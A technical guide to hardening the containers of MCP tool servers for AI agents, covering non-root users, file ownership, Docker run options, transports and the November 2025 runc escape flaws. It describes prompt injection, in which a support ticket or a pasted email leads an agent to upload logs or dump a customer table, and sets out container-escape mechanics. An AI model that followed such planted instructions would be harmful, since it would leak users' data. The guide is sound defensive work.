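# Hardening the containers of AI-agent tool servers: non-root users, minimal images, ports and transports

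## What an AI agent's tool server is and how it runs in a container

A tool server is a program that offers an AI agent functions it can call, such as reading a file or querying a database. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs other software to turn that text into an operation and return the result. Most agents reach their tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In a July 2026 release post, MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits for building with it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds download these kits repeatedly, so the figure is a better measure of activity than of the number of users.

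Many tool servers run in containers, which package a program with the files it needs and isolate it from the rest of the machine. The strength of that isolation depends on a few settings, which the server's developer often sets in a file of five or six lines.

### One tool call, step by step

One example of a tool server, called the project server here, is a small Python program that a developer has written. It has two tools. `read_file` takes a path and returns the text of a file in the developer's project folder. `query_database` takes a statement in SQL, the standard database language, runs it on the company's customer database and returns the rows. The server holds the database password in its environment variables so that it can run these queries.

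The host is the AI application that the developer uses, such as a coding assistant. It uses a separate component, called a client, to hold its connection to each tool server. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of Visual Studio Code, which creates a new client object each time it connects to another server.

Now the developer asks the assistant which customers the outage in `notes/outage.md` affected.

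1. The client has already sent the project server a `tools/list` request. The reply gives each tool's name, a description in plain language, and a schema for its arguments. The host pools the lists from all its servers and puts them before the model.
2. The model picks `read_file` and fills in the path.
3. The host decides whether the call goes ahead, perhaps after asking the developer.
4. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments.
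5. The server runs the function and returns the text of the file.
6. The host adds that text to the conversation. The model reads it, picks `query_database`, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.

The second call, without the version and client details that accompany every request, looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "query_database",
    "arguments": {
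      "sql": "SELECT name FROM customers WHERE region = 'north'"
    }
  }
}
```

The human check happens in the host, at step 3. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a person "should" always be able to deny a call, which in a specification is a strong recommendation but not a requirement. The server receives no information about this check and very little beyond the message above, because the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) keeps the full conversation, consent and security policy in the host. Since the July 2026 revision, the protocol has had no opening handshake or session, so each request is self-contained.

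Any program that can send those few lines to the project server therefore gets customer names back, even if no model chose the call and no one approved it, unless the server checks who sent them. For servers on a network, the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) recommends this check but does not require it.

### The container around the server

A container is a group of processes that the Linux kernel gives its own view of files, network and process list. The kernel is the core of the operating system, the part that decides whether a process may open a file or send a packet. It creates the separate views with a feature called namespaces: a process inside a namespace sees only what belongs to that namespace. The project server in its container finds itself running as process number 1, with a folder `/app` that holds its code and a network interface of its own. Seen from outside,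 it is one more entry in the process list of the host machine, the computer whose kernel runs the containers. (The "host" of MCP is the AI application, an unlucky overlap, so the computer is always "host machine" here.)

A virtual machine isolates programs at a lower level than a container does. It imitates a whole computer and, as Red Hat notes in its comparison of the two, has to include a full operating system with its own kernel. This takes more memory and time; containers start orders of magnitude faster, according to Ubuntu's *What are containers?*. But the second kernel adds a barrier between an attacker and everything else on the host machine. A process in a container shares the host machine's kernel with every other program there, and a flaw in that kernel, or in the software that sets up containers, can let the process out, which security people call an escape.

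The usual kind of container needs a Linux kernel, which Windows and macOS do not have. Docker Desktop, the common way to run containers on those systems, therefore installs a virtual machine to run them in, as Microsoft's *What is Docker?* explains. Code that escapes a container on such a laptop reaches the virtual machine first, but this does little to protect any folders the user has shared with the virtual machine.

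A container starts from an image. Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017), in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, a bulletin of the US standards institute, define an image as a package with all the files required to run a container; the kernel on the host machine supplies the rest. Developers describe an image in a short text file, and for the project server a first attempt might be:

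```dockerfile
FROM python:3.13
WORKDIR /app
COPY requirements.txt server.py ./
RUN pip install -r requirements.txt
CMD ["python", "server.py"]
```

The first line names a base image, which somebody else has already built. Each later instruction that changes files adds a layer on top. One layer holds the two copied files, and another holds the Python packages that `pip` downloads. The last line records what to run. This file works, but it has weaknesses that later sections try to fix. It names no user, and its base image includes a shell, a package manager and a C compiler, none of which the project server needs once it is running. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend that an image contain only the executables and libraries that the application requires. An image that comes close to this, often without a shell or package manager, is called a minimal image.

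When the container starts, it gets its own writable layer, and the image stays unchanged. Deleting the container also deletes that layer, including anything an attacker wrote there. Operators usually replace a running container with a fresh one instead of repairing it, and keep lasting data elsewhere. In the example, the lasting data are the database and the project folder, which the developer has mounted into the container from the host machine. Restarting or replacing the container does not undo damage to either.

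Chandramouli and colleagues also point out that containers shift much of the responsibility for patches and configuration from an operations team to the developer who builds the image. If somebody wrote a tool server over a weekend and published it, that developer may be the only person who ever looks at its settings.

### Users, ports and transports

Linux assigns a numeric user ID (UID) to every process and to the owner of every file. Root is the user with UID 0, and the kernel lets root bypass most permission checks. The process in a container runs as root unless the image or the start command names another user.

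Two further mechanisms can limit what root inside a container can do. Linux divides root's powers into separate capabilities, such as changing the owner of a file or reconfiguring the network, and whoever starts a container can remove them one by one. Docker, the most widely used container software, removes many by default. A user namespace maps root inside the container to an ordinary user on the host machine, so a process that escapes the container has few rights on the host. Docker supports user namespaces but does not turn them on by default.

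A port is a number that tells a machine which of its programs should get an incoming connection. A server also has a listening address, the network address on which it accepts connections. A server listening on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, while one listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts them on every network interface the machine has. A container has its own 127.0.0.1, separate from the host machine's, so people who want to reach a server in a container usually publish its port. A published port is a port on the host that forwards traffic to a port inside the container.

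The transport is the channel that carries MCP messages, and there are three:

- With stdio, the client starts the server as a local process and the two exchange messages over the server's standard input and output, one message per line, as the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* lays down. It works with containers too: the client runs the command that starts the container, and Docker passes the two streams through. The server needs no port.
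- HTTP+SSE was the first network transport. It uses one endpoint for a stream of events from the server and another for the client's messages. The maintainers replaced it in the revision of March 2025 and formally deprecated it in July 2026, with a year for users to move away.
- Streamable HTTP is the current network transport. The server runs as an independent process with a single endpoint, and can answer many clients.

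A message means the same thing on every transport. The `query_database` request above would work equally well as a line on standard input or as the body of a web request from a remote machine.

### Two questions for every setting

An attack surface is everything in a system that an attacker can reach and try to misuse. For a tool server in a container, it helps to ask separately who can send the server a request and what an attacker can do after taking control of its process.

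Taking control of a process means making it run the attacker's code. If the developer had carelessly written `read_file` to paste the path into a shell command, an attacker could send a path ending in a semicolon and a second command, and the shell would run that second command. The attacker would then have everything the process has, including its UID, the files it can open, the programs in the image, the network connections, and the database password.

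| Setting | Question it bears on | What it decides for the project server |
|---|---|---|
| Listening address and published ports | Who can send a request? | Whether the server answers only the developer's own machine, or also the office network or the internet |
| Transport | Who can send a request? | Whether there is a port to connect to at all |
| Non-root user | What can an attacker do in control of the process? | Whether the attacker starts out with UID 0 |
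| File ownership | What can an attacker do in control of the process? | Whether the attacker can rewrite `server.py` or only read it |
| Minimal image | What can an attacker do in control of the process? | Whether a shell, a package manager and a compiler are there to use |

Who can call a tool server and what the server can access are separate security questions. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes the ordinary stdio server as a package that runs under the local user's identity, with that user's files and environment, and that remote networks cannot reach. A bug in such a server therefore exposes the user's whole home directory. Running the server in a container limits that exposure but doesn't change who can call it.

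### Where attacks come from

The simplest attacker is a stranger on the network. Padilla assumes this attacker can send any web request to a server with a public address but knows nothing about its source code. The attacker can still find out what the server offers by calling `tools/list`, which returns the tools with instructions for using them. If the project server answers strangers, the attacker can request the list, find `query_database`, and ask for the customer table. This requires neither exploiting a bug nor taking over a process, so running the server as an ordinary user on a minimal image would not protect the data. Only authentication and the settings that control who can send requests help here.

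A web page in the user's browser may also be able to reach the server. Listening on 127.0.0.1 keeps other machines out, but the browser is on the same machine and runs code from every site the user visits. In DNS rebinding, a website changes the address its name points to, so that a visitor's browser sends requests to a server on the visitor's own machine or network while treating them as traffic to the original site. The browser still puts the site's name in each request's `Origin` header, and the Model Context Protocol specification requires servers using Streamable HTTP to check that header and refuse requests where it is wrong. A web page can't reach a server this way over stdio, which doesn't use a network address.

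The server package itself may also be malicious from the start or compromised later. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that silently sent attackers a blind copy of every email. It also notes that the official MCP registry only required publishers to prove that they owned a code repository or a domain, and did not review their code. An attacker who controls the package controls the process from the moment it starts, so restricting who else can send requests doesn't help. A single malicious dependency installed by the project server's `pip install` line would give an attacker the same control.

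A container with a non-root user and access to few files can protect the rest of the machine from a malicious package. It could not have protected the Postmark users, because that server's job was to send email and the theft required no other permissions. It also doesn't help when the malicious part is the startup command in the client's configuration, because that command runs directly on the user's machine with the client's privileges. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes this attack and gives an example command that installs a package and then uploads the user's private SSH key.

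Hostile text is the hardest of the four to place. Errico and colleagues imagine a customer who writes in a support ticket that debugging the problem requires the agent to collect all the logs it can access, zip them and upload them to a given address. The agent reads the ticket as part of its work and may follow the instruction. In the running example, `outage.md` might contain a pasted customer email with a line asking for the full customer table. The resulting call comes from the right client over the right transport, and a developer who has already approved thirty calls that morning may well approve this one.

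None of the five settings stops that call, because the server is doing what its author built it to do. The database account's rights and the choice of mounted folder limit the loss. The container's settings matter again if the text leads the agent to send an argument that exploits a bug, like the path with a semicolon, because the attacker then controls the process without connecting to it. Errico and colleagues add that an agent can do similar harm without an attacker, by chaining permitted calls in a way that leaks data. The project server would receive the same well-formed requests with or without an attacker.

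## Non-root users and file ownership in published server images

The first container file for the project server doesn't name a user, so the server runs as root, and an attacker who takes control of it also gains root. Adding one line makes the server run as an ordinary user, but how much this helps depends on which files that user owns. The Kafka schema registry server, the server of Riksarkivet (the Swedish National Archives) and FastMCP Runner all run their tools as an ordinary user, but they also make that user the owner of the program's code, which removes part of the protection.

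### The USER instruction and UID 0

According to Docker's reference for container files, `USER` sets the account for the `RUN` commands below it and for the process that later starts in the container. A file without a `USER` line keeps the user of its base image, which is root for `python:3.13` and many other public images. If no image in the chain names a user, Docker defaults to user ID 0, which is root. The build code archived as Debian's *user.go* does this by replacing an empty username with "0".

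The kernel checks permissions by numeric ID. Names such as `root` or `mcp` come from `/etc/passwd`, and each image has its own copy of that file, but all containers share the host's kernel. UID 0 in a container is therefore the same as UID 0 on the host. Docker removes some of root's capabilities and limits which files the process can see, but the kernel still treats the process as root for anything that crosses the container's boundary.

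If the developer has mounted the project folder so that the project server can write to it, an attacker who controls the server as root can leave a program there that is owned by UID 0 and has the setuid bit set. That bit makes a program run with its owner's rights no matter who starts it, so any ordinary account on the host that can reach the folder can run the program and become root. This attack needs no flaw in Docker or the kernel. Root access also helps with attacks that do exploit a flaw, such as the runc escapes of November 2025, which would have been much harder if the container had run as a non-root user.

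A user namespace breaks the link between the two zeros. In the example from Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace*, the line `testuser:231072:65536` in a configuration file reserves 65,536 numbers for containers, starting at 231072. Root in the container becomes UID 231072 on the host machine, where no account has that number and the setuid trick gains nothing. An administrator has to turn this on for the whole Docker installation with a setting called `userns-remap`. In rootless mode, a different arrangement, Docker itself runs without root. Docker's *UID/GID mapping* gives the arithmetic for both. For a developer with UID 1000 and the range above, it works out like this:

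| UID in the container | On the host machine, by default | With `userns-remap` | In rootless mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 231072 | 1000 |
| 1000 | 1000 | 232072 | 232071 |
| 10001 | 10001 | 241073 | 241072 |

In rootless mode, root in the container has the developer's user ID on the host. A root process that escapes the container can't administer the machine, but it can read the developer's private keys, so running the server as a non-root user is still worthwhile.

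Docker recommends non-root users first, and remapping for programs that must run as root. Remapping doesn't work for containers that share the host machine's network. The Kafka project's start commands, which Glama (a directory of MCP servers) reproduces, all contain `--network host`, so anyone using remapping has to turn it off for that container to run them.

### The Kafka server: code that its user can unlock

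Kafka passes streams of messages between programs, and a schema registry stores the formats that those messages must follow. This MCP server gives an agent more than fifty tools for working with a registry. Its container file, also on Glama, runs to over a hundred lines, of which these bear on users and ownership:

```dockerfile
RUN groupadd -r mcp && useradd -r -g mcp -d /app -s /bin/bash mcp
# ...
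COPY --chown=mcp:mcp kafka_schema_registry_unified_mcp.py .
# ...
RUN chmod -R 750 /app && chmod 550 /app/*.py
USER mcp
RUN umask 077
```

The first line creates a group and a user called `mcp` without specifying their IDs, so the build picks free ones. A later line, not shown here, makes `mcp` the owner of the folder `/app`. The build then uses `COPY --chown` to copy in the server's own Python files, one line per file, and make `mcp` their owner. Without that flag, root would own them, which is Docker's default for files copied from the developer's disk. Root still owns the Python libraries, because the build copies them to `/usr/local` without the flag.

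`chmod` sets permissions with three digits, for the owner, the group and everyone else. Each digit is the sum of 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for executing. Mode 550 lets the owner and group read and execute a file but gives nobody write permission, so the code appears to be protected from changes.

But `mcp` owns the files, and on Linux a file's owner can change its permissions at any time. Code running as `mcp` can overwrite the server after one call to `os.chmod`. It can also replace the files without that call, because mode 750 on `/app` lets `mcp` write to the folder. Anyone who can write to a folder can delete and replace the files in it, whatever the files' permissions.

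This matters for the server's read-only mode. An operator can set the environment variable `VIEWONLY` to protect a production registry, and in a more recent version, which Glama also lists, a setting called `MCP_EDITION` has `viewer` as its default. Both are checks inside the Python program. An attacker inside the container can't change the variables that Docker will pass to the server at its next start, but as `mcp` the attacker can rewrite the code that reads them. After a restart of the same container, every client gets the writing tools on a server that its operator believes to be read-only. (Replacing the container with a fresh one brings the original code back.)

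Root-owned code offers limited protection. An attacker who runs code as `mcp` already has the registry's address and password, and can send changes to the registry directly. If that password has write access, read-only mode doesn't stop them. Root-owned code protects later sessions, when other agents and users still trust the server after the attacker's first way in has closed.

Root ownership also protects against weaker bugs that let an attacker write a file without running any code, such as an export tool that accepts any path. Mode 550 does block a direct overwrite of the server here, but the attacker can still add a file to `/app` named after a standard Python module that the server uses, such as `json.py`. Python searches `/app` before its own library. The container's health check starts a new Python process every 30 seconds and imports the server's main module, so the planted file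 would run within half a minute. If root owned `/app` and everything in it, both writes would fail.

The last line, `RUN umask 077`, has no effect on the running server. A process's umask removes permissions from the files that process creates, and 077 removes all access for the group and everyone else. Docker runs each `RUN` line in a new shell and saves only the changes to files, so this umask is lost when the shell exits. The server later starts with the default umask, usually 022, which leaves new files readable to everyone. An older copy of Docker's documentation, in the source code of Google's Fuchsia operating system, warns that the effect of `RUN cd /tmp` is lost in the same way, and Docker's *Building best practices* shows that a variable remains set after a `RUN unset`.

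The umask has to be set in the server's own process, either with `os.umask(0o077)` at the top of the program or in a start script that then starts Python. Failing to set it there matters little in a container with one user. It matters more if the server writes exports to a mounted folder, where other accounts on the host machine can read them.

### Riksarkivet's server and FastMCP Runner

Riksarkivet's container file, in the version on Glama that builds on `python:3.12-alpine`, creates a user `ra-mcp` with the fixed UID 1000. It copies in the program and then runs this line:

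```dockerfile
RUN mkdir -p /app/data && chown -R ra-mcp:ra-mcp /app
```

The `-R` flag applies the change of owner to everything under `/app`, which by then includes the server's packages and its virtual environment, the folder with the Python libraries and the `ra` command that starts the server. No `chmod` follows, so a bug that only allows file writes is enough to replace the program or any library it loads. The line was presumably meant to give the server a writable data folder. Ending it with `/app/data` would have done that and left the rest owned by root.

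When it starts, the FastMCP Runner image downloads another image and runs the MCP server inside that second image. According to FastMCP Runner's *Security*, it has to start as root to create folders with the right owners, set permissions on the unpacked files and run `su-exec`, a small program that switches to another user. `su-exec` then replaces itself with the MCP server, running as UID 1000, so no root process remains.

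FastMCP Runner runs as root until it switches to UID 1000, including while it unpacks someone else's image. To limit the danger, it copies only application folders such as `/app` and `/data`, not system folders such as `/bin` and `/etc`, so a hostile image can't replace the runner's own start script. Its threat model still assumes that the operator trusts the image.

Just before switching to the non-root user, FastMCP Runner makes UID 1000 the owner of the application folders, and its runtime conditions include read-write access to `/app`. The server can therefore modify its own application files, although, as documented, it can't modify system files.

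Published advice disagrees about who should own the files in an image. Datadog's *chown flag exists*, a rule for an automatic checker, flags every use of `--chown` because it can leave programs writable by the user who runs them. *Resolve unable to find user nonroot*, from Chainguard, a company that sells minimal images, adds `--chown` to fix problems caused by root-owned files. Datadog is closer to right about code, because a server only has to read its code, and any user can read root-owned files with ordinary permissions. But the rule is too broad, because it also covers data folders, which the server does need to own. Datadog suggests changing owners at startup, which requires a container that starts as root, as FastMCP Runner does.

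### Numbers that collide on mounted folders

When the developer mounts a folder from the host machine, its files keep their numeric owners. The kernel identifies users by UID, so it treats `ra-mcp` in the container and the developer outside it as the same user if both have UID 1000. Palo Alto Networks points out that common Linux distributions give UID 1000 to the first ordinary account, so on a typical Linux laptop the Riksarkivet server and any process that FastMCP Runner starts have the developer's UID. They can read mounted files that the developer has closed to everyone else and rewrite any file in a folder mounted with write access. A process that escapes the container also keeps that UID.

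The Kafka file has a related problem. Debian usually gives system accounts UIDs just below 1000, a range the host also uses for its own services. The UID `mcp` gets depends on the accounts already in the base image, so it can change with a rebuild. Docker's build guide recommends setting an explicit UID for this reason.

Palo Alto Networks recommends user IDs (UIDs) above 10,000, which hardly any real account has. Docker's `docker init` template, as reproduced by Collabnix, uses 10001. The container file on Glama for n8n-mcp, a tool server for the automation software n8n, derives the UID from a hash of the build time so that nobody can predict it. That seems not worth the trouble, because an unpredictable UID avoids collisions no better than a fixed high one, and an operator who wants to give the server a writable folder has to look up the UID after every build.

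On Windows and macOS, Docker Desktop runs containers in a virtual machine. Docker (2024) notes that a user's own UID will almost certainly have no match in that virtual machine.

### Capabilities, no-new-privileges and a read-only filesystem

Three options of the `docker run` command go with a non-root user, and they work on images that somebody else built.

`--cap-drop ALL` removes every capability, including `CAP_NET_RAW`, which Docker grants by default and which lets a process build network packets by hand. Docker's release notes describe a 2020 flaw in which an attacker with a root process in a container could use this capability to send arbitrary packets to the host machine. Either running as a non-root user or dropping the capability would have blocked this. Docker gives a non-root process no active capabilities, but dropping them also prevents the process from regaining them by starting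 a program that has them.

`--security-opt no-new-privileges` blocks the most common way for a non-root process to regain root. Many images contain a few setuid programs, such as `su`, and a flaw in one of them can give an ordinary user root access. With this option, the kernel ignores the setuid bit.

`--read-only` makes the container's own filesystem unwritable, whoever owns the files. This fixes the ownership mistake in the Kafka image without a rebuild. For the Riksarkivet image, the operator also has to mount something writable at `/app/data`. FastMCP Runner can't use the option on its own, because it unpacks the server into `/app` at each start. It also can't run with all capabilities dropped, since changing file owners and switching users each require a capability.

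Red Hat's guidance for MCP servers recommends a read-only filesystem, with writes limited to folders such as `/tmp`, to guard against persistent changes and "tool poisoning". Tool poisoning usually refers to hostile instructions in a tool's description. A read-only filesystem stops an attacker from editing a description in the container, but it doesn't protect against a package that arrives with a poisoned description.

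### Kubernetes and the numeric UID

Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers across a group of machines, has a setting, `runAsNonRoot: true`, that prevents containers from starting as root. The database company Neo4j documents the resulting error for an image whose user is root. IBM's *Pod stuck in CreateContainerConfigError* describes an image with the user `node`, which Kubernetes also refused because it "cannot verify user is non-root". The image's own `/etc/passwd` maps the name to a UID, and it could map `node` to UID 0, which is root. The refusal is deliberate, since Kubernetes' own tests check for it in a copy of the source code at Microlab NTUA.

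The Kafka and Riksarkivet files both end with a named user, so neither image starts under this setting unless the operator supplies a numeric UID with `runAsUser`. UID 1000 works for Riksarkivet but would probably break the Kafka server. In the Kafka image, `mcp` has a different UID, and modes 750 and 550 deny access to everyone except `mcp` and its group, so the process couldn't read its own code.

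FastMCP Runner fails the check because it starts as root, and running it as another user removes the permissions it needs to start. Cloud Security Alliance's *top 20 dockerfile best practices* warns that such images may not work on OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, which by default picks a random UID for each container. It advises running as non-root without depending on a particular UID. Root-owned code that everyone can read meets that condition.

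### Ports below 1024

FastMCP Runner's documentation is out of date in saying that its unprivileged user cannot bind to ports below 1024, because Docker's current defaults allow it. Linux traditionally reserved those ports for root or for processes with the `CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE` capability, and many images ran as root for that reason alone (raesene, 2021, *containers and low ports*). Version 4.11 of the kernel made the boundary adjustable. Since version 20.10.0 (December 2020), Docker has by default let processes without capabilities bind to low ports, according to its release notes. It does this by setting the boundary to 0 in the containers it creates, instead of the kernel's default of 1024 (*Non-root user able to bind to port 80; why?*, Docker forum).

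Docker still warned in a 2024 post on `USER` that a non-root user might not be able to use low ports. That remains true in some setups. A container run with `--network host` uses the host's threshold for unprivileged ports, normally 1024, and the developer Nick Janetakis describes access errors on low ports after upgrades to Kubernetes 1.24 or later. MCP servers rarely have this problem. The Kafka server uses port 8000 and Riksarkivet's uses 7860, so wanting a low port is no reason to run a tool server as root.

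### The project server, corrected

This version keeps the same large base image and changes only users and ownership:

```dockerfile
FROM python:3.13
WORKDIR /app
COPY requirements.txt ./
RUN pip install --no-cache-dir -r requirements.txt
COPY --chmod=444 server.py ./
USER 10001:10001
CMD ["python", "server.py"]
```

The `USER` line comes after the installation, so root owns the libraries as well as `server.py`. `--chmod=444` makes the file readable to everyone. Without it, `COPY` keeps the permissions from the developer's disk, so a file that only the developer could read would be readable only by root in the image. The project server writes no files, so it needs no data folder. A server that writes files would need one more line before `USER`, such as `RUN install -d -o 10001 -g 10001 /app/data`, and a volume mounted at `/app/data` at run time.

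The client starts the container over stdio, with no published port:

```bash
docker run -i --rm \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --mount type=bind,src=/home/dev/project,dst=/project,readonly \
  --env DB_PASSWORD \
  project-server
```

In the table, the attacker already runs code inside the server, for instance through the careless shell command in `read_file`.

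| Line or option | Attacker action it stops |
|---|---|
| `RUN pip install` before `USER` | Planting code in a library that the server loads at its next start |
| `COPY --chmod=444`, without `--chown` | Rewriting `server.py`, for example to add a hidden tool |
| `USER 10001` | Installing system packages, reading files reserved for root, and leaving a setuid-root program in a mounted folder |
| `:10001` after the UID | Using files open to the root group, which Docker assigns when a user has no group of its own |
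| `--read-only` | Leaving files anywhere in the image's folders, even if a later build gets an owner wrong |
| `--tmpfs /tmp` | Running a downloaded program directly from `/tmp`, since Docker forbids execution there by default; a Python script still runs |
| `--cap-drop ALL` | Regaining a power such as `CAP_NET_RAW` through another program |
| `no-new-privileges` | Becoming root through a flaw in `su` or another setuid program |
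| `readonly` on the mount | Adding a Git hook to the project, a script that Git runs as the developer at the next commit |
| `--rm` | Keeping changes in the container's writable layer after it stops |

The remaining lines add no protection. `FROM`, `WORKDIR` and `CMD` build and start the server, `-i` connects the client to it, and `--env` passes in the password, which an attacker who controls the process can still use.

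If the project folder is writable, an attacker can use a Git hook to run code outside the container as the developer, without a container escape. A non-root user prevents this only if its UID has no write access to the folder, while mounting the folder `readonly` works for every UID.

### How this compares with published requirements

The MCP Server Security Standard's *MCP-DEPLOY-01* requires servers in containers to run with a UID other than 0 and recommends that they drop all capabilities they don't need. Red Hat also calls for a read-only filesystem, a minimal base image and limits on network traffic. The corrected example meets MCP-DEPLOY-01 and Red Hat's requirements on users, capabilities and the filesystem, but it still has a large base image and unrestricted outbound network access. It also adds root-owned code and `no-new-privileges`, which neither list includes. Omitting file ownership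 does less harm in Red Hat's list because the read-only filesystem provides most of the same protection.

One test in MCP-DEPLOY-01 runs `whoami` in the container with `docker exec`, and the other tries to write to `/usr/bin`. Neither checks the server process's UID or who owns its code. The Kafka image passes both, although its user can rewrite the server's code. FastMCP Runner fails the first, although its server runs as UID 1000, because `docker exec` starts commands as the image's default user, which is still root. Reading `/proc/1/status` in the container would show the server's UID, and `ls -ln /app` would show who owns its code.

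The standard's sample container file creates a user with UID 1000, the number most likely to collide with a developer's account. The official Node.js image it builds on already has a user with that UID, so the `useradd` command should fail.

Running a server as non-root may not keep an attacker with a compromised tool away from host files in a mounted folder. Red Hat's claim that it keeps the attacker away from files on the host machine is therefore too strong for any server with such a folder, including the many tool servers meant to read the developer's files.

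### Failed writes and other costs

The most common problem with a non-root server is that it can't write where its user expects it to. Docker's 2024 post lists this and one other common problem, folders inside the image that the new user can't read or write. If the developer adds a `write_file` tool to the project server and removes `readonly` from the mount, the tool still fails because the folder belongs to UID 1000 and the server runs as 10001. The server already couldn't read private files with mode 600. Some libraries also fail without a home folder for their caches or an entry in `/etc/passwd`.

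Creating an output folder for UID 10001 and mounting only that folder with write access is a better fix than deleting the `USER` line. But the developer then needs administrator rights to clean up the files the server leaves there.

For development, Collabnix suggests running the container under the developer's own UID and GID so that file ownership matches. This brings back the UID collision that a high UID avoids, and a process that escapes the container would have the developer's rights. Much of the protection inside the container remains, since root still owns the code and the filesystem is still read-only. If the developer mounts the project read-only and gives the server write access to a single output folder, the server can write its files but can't change the Git hooks.

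## The runc container escapes of November 2025

When a developer types `docker run`, Docker calls runc, a small program that sets up the container and starts the server inside it. Podman and Kubernetes also rely on runc, according to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, so a flaw in runc affects a large share of the containers on Linux. On 5 November 2025, runc's maintainers disclosed three flaws that could let an attacker break out of a container and take over the host machine. Running the server as a non-root user would have blocked two of them.

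### What runc does before the server starts

runc works from a configuration that lists the container's files, mounts, user and limits. It normally runs as root on the host machine. It creates the namespaces, assembles the container's filesystem, closes off certain kernel files, applies security labels, switches to the configured user and starts the server.

The kernel files are in `/proc`, a folder that doesn't exist on any disk. The kernel generates their contents when a program reads them, and writing to some of them changes how the kernel behaves. `/proc/sys/kernel/core_pattern` can name a program for the kernel to run whenever another program crashes. The kernel runs that program with full root privileges on the host, outside every container. Writing to `/proc/sysrq-trigger` can crash the host.

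A container needs most of `/proc` to work, so runc can't leave it out. It makes some files read-only and masks others by mounting something harmless on top of them, usually the empty device `/dev/null`. (A mount makes a file or folder appear at a chosen path.)

### The same error in three places

All three flaws come from runc using a path inside the container without making sure that it still led to the right file. While runc was still setting up the container, an attacker who controlled another container with access to the same folder could replace the file with a symbolic link, which redirects to another path. Programmers call this a race condition. The maintainers' announcement, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025), describes all three as easy mistakes to make.

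**CVE-2025-31133** is a flaw in how runc masks sensitive files by mounting the container's `/dev/null` over them. runc didn't properly check that `/dev/null` was the real device before mounting it. If it was a link to a kernel file, runc mounted that file instead and left it writable. In a weaker variant, `/dev/null` was missing and runc skipped the masking without an error. GitLab's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025) explains that this variant exposed sensitive information but didn't allow an escape, because `core_pattern` and `sysrq-trigger` have read-only mounts that don't depend on `/dev/null`.

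**CVE-2025-52565** is a flaw in how runc mounts a terminal device at `/dev/console` when a container has a terminal. Replacing that device with a link again gave the container a writable kernel file. According to OSV's *GHSA-qw9x-cqr3-wc7r* (2025), this was possible because runc mounted the console before it applied the masks and read-only mounts.

**CVE-2025-52881** let an attacker redirect the writes that runc makes to `/proc` during setup, for example to apply a security label or change a kernel setting. The attacker could send such a write to a different file in `/proc`. If that file ignored the write, the container started without its label. If the file was dangerous to write to, runc's write could do the damage. OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025) notes that writing the name of Docker's default label to `sysrq-trigger` would crash the machine. The fix for a 2019 flaw had only made runc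 check that it was writing to a real `/proc` file. The maintainers had discussed the remaining gap at conferences and were still working on a fuller fix when they received the report.

### Who was exposed, and which versions have the fix

To exploit these flaws, an attacker needs some control over how containers start, including their mounts. Someone who takes over the running project server through the unsafe shell command in `read_file` doesn't have that control, so they couldn't escape the container with these flaws alone.

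Installing other people's servers is riskier. A container file can request special mounts for its build steps, and Tõnis Tiigi of Docker showed that this was enough to exploit the flaws. A developer who downloaded an unfamiliar tool server and built its image could therefore have given an attacker control of the machine before starting the server.

| Flaw | Affected runc versions | First fixed versions |
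|---|---|---|
| Masking, CVE-2025-31133 | All known versions before the fixes | 1.2.8, 1.3.3, 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| Console, CVE-2025-52565 | 1.0.0-rc3 and later, before the fixes | 1.2.8, 1.3.3, 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| Redirected write, CVE-2025-52881 | All known versions before the fixes | 1.2.8, 1.3.3, 1.4.0-rc.3 |

The maintainers no longer supported runc 1.1 and earlier, so those versions got no fix. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) updated runc to 1.3.3 in releases 22.04 through 25.10. Two other container runtimes, crun and youki, appeared to have similar flaws.

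The versions in the table are no longer recent enough, because Sarai (2026), in *CVE-2026-41579*, announced another runc flaw in June 2026. Versions 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3 fix it. The flaw is minor (3.3 out of 10 for severity), and attackers can't exploit it under Docker. The 1.2 branch got no fix, because runc's release notes had scheduled its support to end in April 2026. The command `docker version` shows which runc version an installation uses.

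Each of the three November flaws scored 7.3. In *Runc Vulnerabilities Can Be Exploited to Escape Containers*, Kovacs gives the score as 4.0, which is the version number of the scoring system. About a week after the disclosure, Kovacs also reported that there was no evidence that the flaws had been exploited in real attacks.

### What would have blocked each flaw

Many Linux systems also have AppArmor or SELinux, which add rules on top of ordinary file permissions. AppArmor, common on Ubuntu and Debian, gives a process a profile of what it may do. SELinux, common on Fedora and Red Hat's systems, labels processes and files, and its rules use those labels to determine which files a process may use. Either can deny root something that file permissions would allow.

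The next table gives the defences in the maintainers' advisories. "Rootless" means that runc itself runs without root rights on the host machine.

| Flaw | Non-root user with `no-new-privileges` | User namespace | Rootless runc | AppArmor or SELinux, default rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, CVE-2025-31133 | Yes. Only root may write to the kernel files. | Yes. The container's root is an ordinary user to the kernel. | Yes. It includes a user namespace, and runc has no root rights either. | AppArmor yes, because Docker's profile blocks the writes. SELinux no, because the mount gets the container's own label. |
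| Console, CVE-2025-52565 | Yes. Only root may write to the kernel files. | Yes. The container's root is an ordinary user to the kernel. | Yes. It includes a user namespace, and runc has no root rights either. | AppArmor no, because its profile allows access to `/dev/console`. SELinux yes, because the mounted file keeps its protected label. |
| Redirected write, CVE-2025-52881 | Not listed as a defence. runc makes the write, whatever user the server has. | Not listed as a defence. runc itself can still be root on the host machine. | Yes. runc has no right to write to the dangerous files. | Neither. The rules normally let runc write to these files, and the attack can remove the container's label. |

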